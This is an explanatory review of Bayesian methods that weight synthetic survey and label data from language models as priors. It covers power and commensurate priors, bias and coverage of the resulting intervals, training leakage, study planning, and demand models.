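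Data from a hundred people are enough to rule out a large λ but not to choose among small ones. The real data are about a tenth as probable at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 0, where no synthetic data are used. Compared with λ = 0, they are 1.4 times as probable at the best value and 0.9 times as probable at 0.02, so they barely distinguish between values from 0 to 0.02.

Calibration can also give the synthetic data too much weight. If 500 of the 1,000 synthetic respondents had said yes, matching the real share exactly, every increase in λ would make the real data more probable. Misra therefore caps λ well below 1, so that unlimited synthetic data cannot overwhelm the real data. A cap also guards against chance agreement. If the true share is 45%, a survey of 100 people will still show 50% or more about 18% of the time. A researcher who saw 50% in both samples and set λ to 1 would report an interval from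 47% to 53%, which excludes the true share.

Even so, setting the prior's weight from the data is better than accepting the model's own confidence. In Zou and Liu's tests, the models' ranges contained the true coefficients between 10% and 100% of the time. When the real data were used to set how tightly to hold to the models' values, the harm from a badly wrong value, measured against a standard weak prior, fell to about a quarter. On 18 further problems, the models' values improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. A mixture that weighted the prior by its fit to the data was safer than a rule that accepted or rejected the prior outright, which accepted a harmful one.

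### Power, commensurate and catalytic priors

Misra's formula has the same form as the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 (*From priors to performance*, 2026). The power prior raises the likelihood of historical data to a power between 0 and 1. A researcher running a clinical trial might include 200 control patients from an earlier trial at a power of 0.5, so they count as 100. Those patients were real, and the researcher can look up who they were. Their number also limits their influence, whereas a language model can produce as many answers as anyone wants.

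Statisticians have long struggled to choose the power, which sets how much weight the old data receive. The review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reports that performance depends critically on this choice. Adaptive power priors reduce the weight when old and new data conflict, but an atypical new sample can mislead them. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) explains that a normalised version treats the power as unknown and averages over its possible values.

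The same paper describes the commensurate prior, which seems better suited to unlimited synthetic data. It gives the external source and the current study separate parameters, and adds a third for how far apart the two are likely to be. When the external source is a language model, the third parameter describes the likely gap between synthetic and real answers. If the gap has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and opinion is roughly evenly divided, synthetic answers never carry more weight than 0.25/0.1² = 25 real ones, however many the researcher generates. If 70% of a very large synthetic sample and 50 of 100 real people were in favour, the posterior mean would be about 54%. The researcher still has to know the typical size of the gap, and the obvious way to estimate it is from past questions with known answers.

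Catalytic priors use synthetic data to stabilise a complicated statistical model when there is too little data to estimate it well. In the procedure Polson and Sokolov describe, the researcher fits a much simpler model to the same data, generates artificial outcomes from it, and includes them at a reduced weight when fitting the complicated model. In one version, each of m artificial observations has weight α/m, so their total weight is α regardless of m. Because the artificial outcomes come from the researcher's own sample, they make the estimates more stable without adding outside knowledge.

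### AI-powered Bayesian inference

*AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025) uses a language model's outside knowledge to form a prior for the whole distribution of the data instead of for one parameter. Misra describes this as treating the model as an objective source. O'Hagan and Ročková call their prior subjective, but they accept the model's output for a given prompt as is and leave out how the researcher arrived at the prompt.

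Their method works as follows:

1. The AI model generates m artificial cases, or labels m real cases that nobody has labelled.
2. The researcher gives every real and artificial case a random weight. On average, the artificial cases receive a share α/(α + n) of the total, where n is the number of real cases.
3. The researcher computes the estimate from the weighted cases.
4. They repeat the process with new weights many times, and the spread of the estimates forms the posterior.

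The parameter α plays the same role as λ multiplied by the number of synthetic answers. In the yes/no example, an α of 10 gives a posterior mean of (7 + 50)/110 = 0.52. The researcher does not have to assume a particular form for the data, and can apply the method to anything from an average to a neural network.

O'Hagan and Ročková trained a small neural network to tell six skin diseases apart from symptoms, using 58 patients with known diagnoses. GPT-4o, which was right about 60% of the time on its own, diagnosed the other patients. Adding its diagnoses helped most at an α of 1, raising accuracy by about 5%, but made the network worse at an α above 10. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because O'Hagan and Ročková ran the test only ten times and chose the best α from the same accuracy figures.

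A second test used 1,000 galaxy images labelled by volunteers and about 15,000 labelled by a computer-vision model. The 90% credible intervals for the share of spiral galaxies had the right coverage up to an α of about 200. Two automatic methods for choosing α gave 753 and 783, so a researcher who used either would have trusted the vision model almost four times as much as its accuracy justified.

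### Bias and coverage

A Bayesian credible interval describes what the researcher should believe if the prior is sound, and nothing guarantees that it will contain the true value 95% of the time. For an average, the prior shifts the estimate by about

α/(α + n) × [β(Q) − β(P)],

which is the prior's share of the total weight times the real–synthetic gap. If α stays fixed, the shift shrinks as the researcher collects more real data. If α grows in proportion to n, the shift never goes away.

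When the true share is 50%, the synthetic share is 70% and the researcher has 100 real answers, coverage is roughly 95% if the synthetic answers count as 10 real ones. It drops to about 65% if they count as 50, and to about 10% if they count as 100. A modest weight therefore does little harm even when the model is badly wrong, but it also adds little information.

In *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, Choi and O'Hagan (2026) estimated a quantile of gene activity in yeast. They based the prior on an AI model's predictions and gave it the same total weight as the real measurements. The 90% intervals almost never contained the true value. In a regression of income on age, coverage worsened as they added real data, because they increased the prior's weight at the same rate.

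To fix this, they correct the synthetic data before using them in the prior. For a single numerical outcome, they match percentiles, so a prediction at the 30th percentile of the model's predictions is replaced with the value at the 30th percentile of the real measurements. This restored coverage to about 90% in both tests. The corrected intervals were about as good as those from prediction-powered inference, so the Bayesian method has little practical advantage over subtracting the error when estimating an average or a regression coefficient.

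The correction helped more with the skin-disease network. Choi and O'Hagan repeated that test 100 times with GPT-5.5. Uncorrected diagnoses raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and only within a narrow range of weights. Corrected diagnoses raised it by up to 4.9 points and helped at every weight they tried, from 0.01 to 64 times that of the real data. Correcting the synthetic data first therefore makes a poor choice of weight less harmful, although the correction needs real measurements too.

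### Overlap between the real and synthetic data

Misra assumes no training leakage. If the 100 real answers came from a published survey that the model had memorised, the synthetic answers would agree with them for that reason alone. The posterior would count the same people twice, and calibration would raise λ because of the agreement. A similar problem arises if a researcher sees the real answers and then adjusts the prompt so that the synthetic answers match them. Misra shows that the order of the two updates does not affect the posterior, but this holds only if the researcher would have used the same prompt either way.

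Without any real data, how certain the result looks depends on λ. With a flat prior and 700 yes answers out of 1,000 synthetic ones, the interval runs from 67% to 73% when λ is 1, and from about 39% to 89% when λ is 0.01. The synthetic data provide no basis for choosing between these values.

### Planning a study

Errors in a prior do less damage when the researcher uses the prior to plan a study and then analyses only the real results. Misra suggests using synthetic data to estimate the likely size of an effect before an experiment. Suppose 10,000 synthetic participants, split into two groups, show an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.02. If the real effect is the same size, 98 real people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

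With a flat prior and a λ of 0.01, the foundation prior for the effect is still centred on 0.4, but its standard deviation is 0.02/√0.01 = 0.2. Averaged over this prior, the chance of a significant positive result with 98 people per group is only 69%. Allowing for uncertainty about the effect therefore raises the sample needed for an 80% chance to about 176 people per group.

Lowering λ widens the prior without moving its centre, though, so it does not correct an effect that is too large on average. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, found that GPT-4's estimates were larger than the human results in 68.4% of replications of scenario studies and 52.9% of survey experiments. The second figure is close to what an unbiased method would produce, so the risk of planning too small a study depends on the kind of experiment. An original prior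 centred on zero would help, because lowering λ would then also move the expected effect towards zero.

Misra cites a medical example, *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025), in which Arai, Selby and colleagues asked two language models for priors on the number of adverse events per patient at different hospitals. The models stated the priors directly and generated no synthetic patients. The researchers then tested these priors on data from 468 patients in a prostate cancer trial. With the best prior, predictions based on 262 patients were at least as good as predictions based on 328 patients with a prior from earlier research.

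That saving of a fifth is less certain than it sounds. Six of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and temperature did worse than the conventional prior and one tied, although Arai and colleagues report that all the language-model priors beat it. They picked the best combination and measured the saving on the same trial. The differences between priors were also small compared with the variation between parts of the data. A team planning a new trial would not know which combination to use.

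### Demand models that can reject the synthetic input

Misra prefers uses in which real data can override the generative model's output, and gives the example of a random-coefficient demand model. Economists use such models to predict sales when shoppers differ in how much they care about price and other features. But sales figures show only shoppers' combined purchases, so the researcher has to guess what kinds of shopper there might be.

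Misra has a language model supply the guesses. The researcher writes many prompts describing different shoppers, and the language model chooses among real products at real prices for each one. Fitting a standard choice model to each set of synthetic choices gives one type of shopper per prompt. The prompts can be as subjective as the researcher likes, since the aim is to cover a wide range of behaviour. The researcher then estimates the share w_b of each type b from real sales:

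real market share = Σ_b w_b × (share predicted for type b) + error,

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose the prompts produce three types of shopper. Bargain hunters buy a brand 90% of the time at a low price and 10% at a high one. For loyal customers the figures are 60% and 50%, and for status seekers, who like expensive brands, 30% and 70%. If the brand's real market share is 66% at the low price and 42% at the high one, the only weights that fit are 20% bargain hunters, 80% loyal customers and no status seekers, which means the status seekers exist only in the language model's output.

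This design needs no λ, because the synthetic choices never count as evidence about how common a type is. Generating a million more choices by status seekers would leave their weight at zero. But real data cannot supply a type that no prompt produced. If some shoppers buy only what their friends buy, and the researcher did not describe them, the regression will attribute their purchases to the types it includes. Misra allows researchers to add types by hand, and checking the fitted model against sales at prices left out of the estimation would help reveal a missing type. Misra has not tested the procedure on real sales, so how well language models cover the range of actual shoppers remains an open question.
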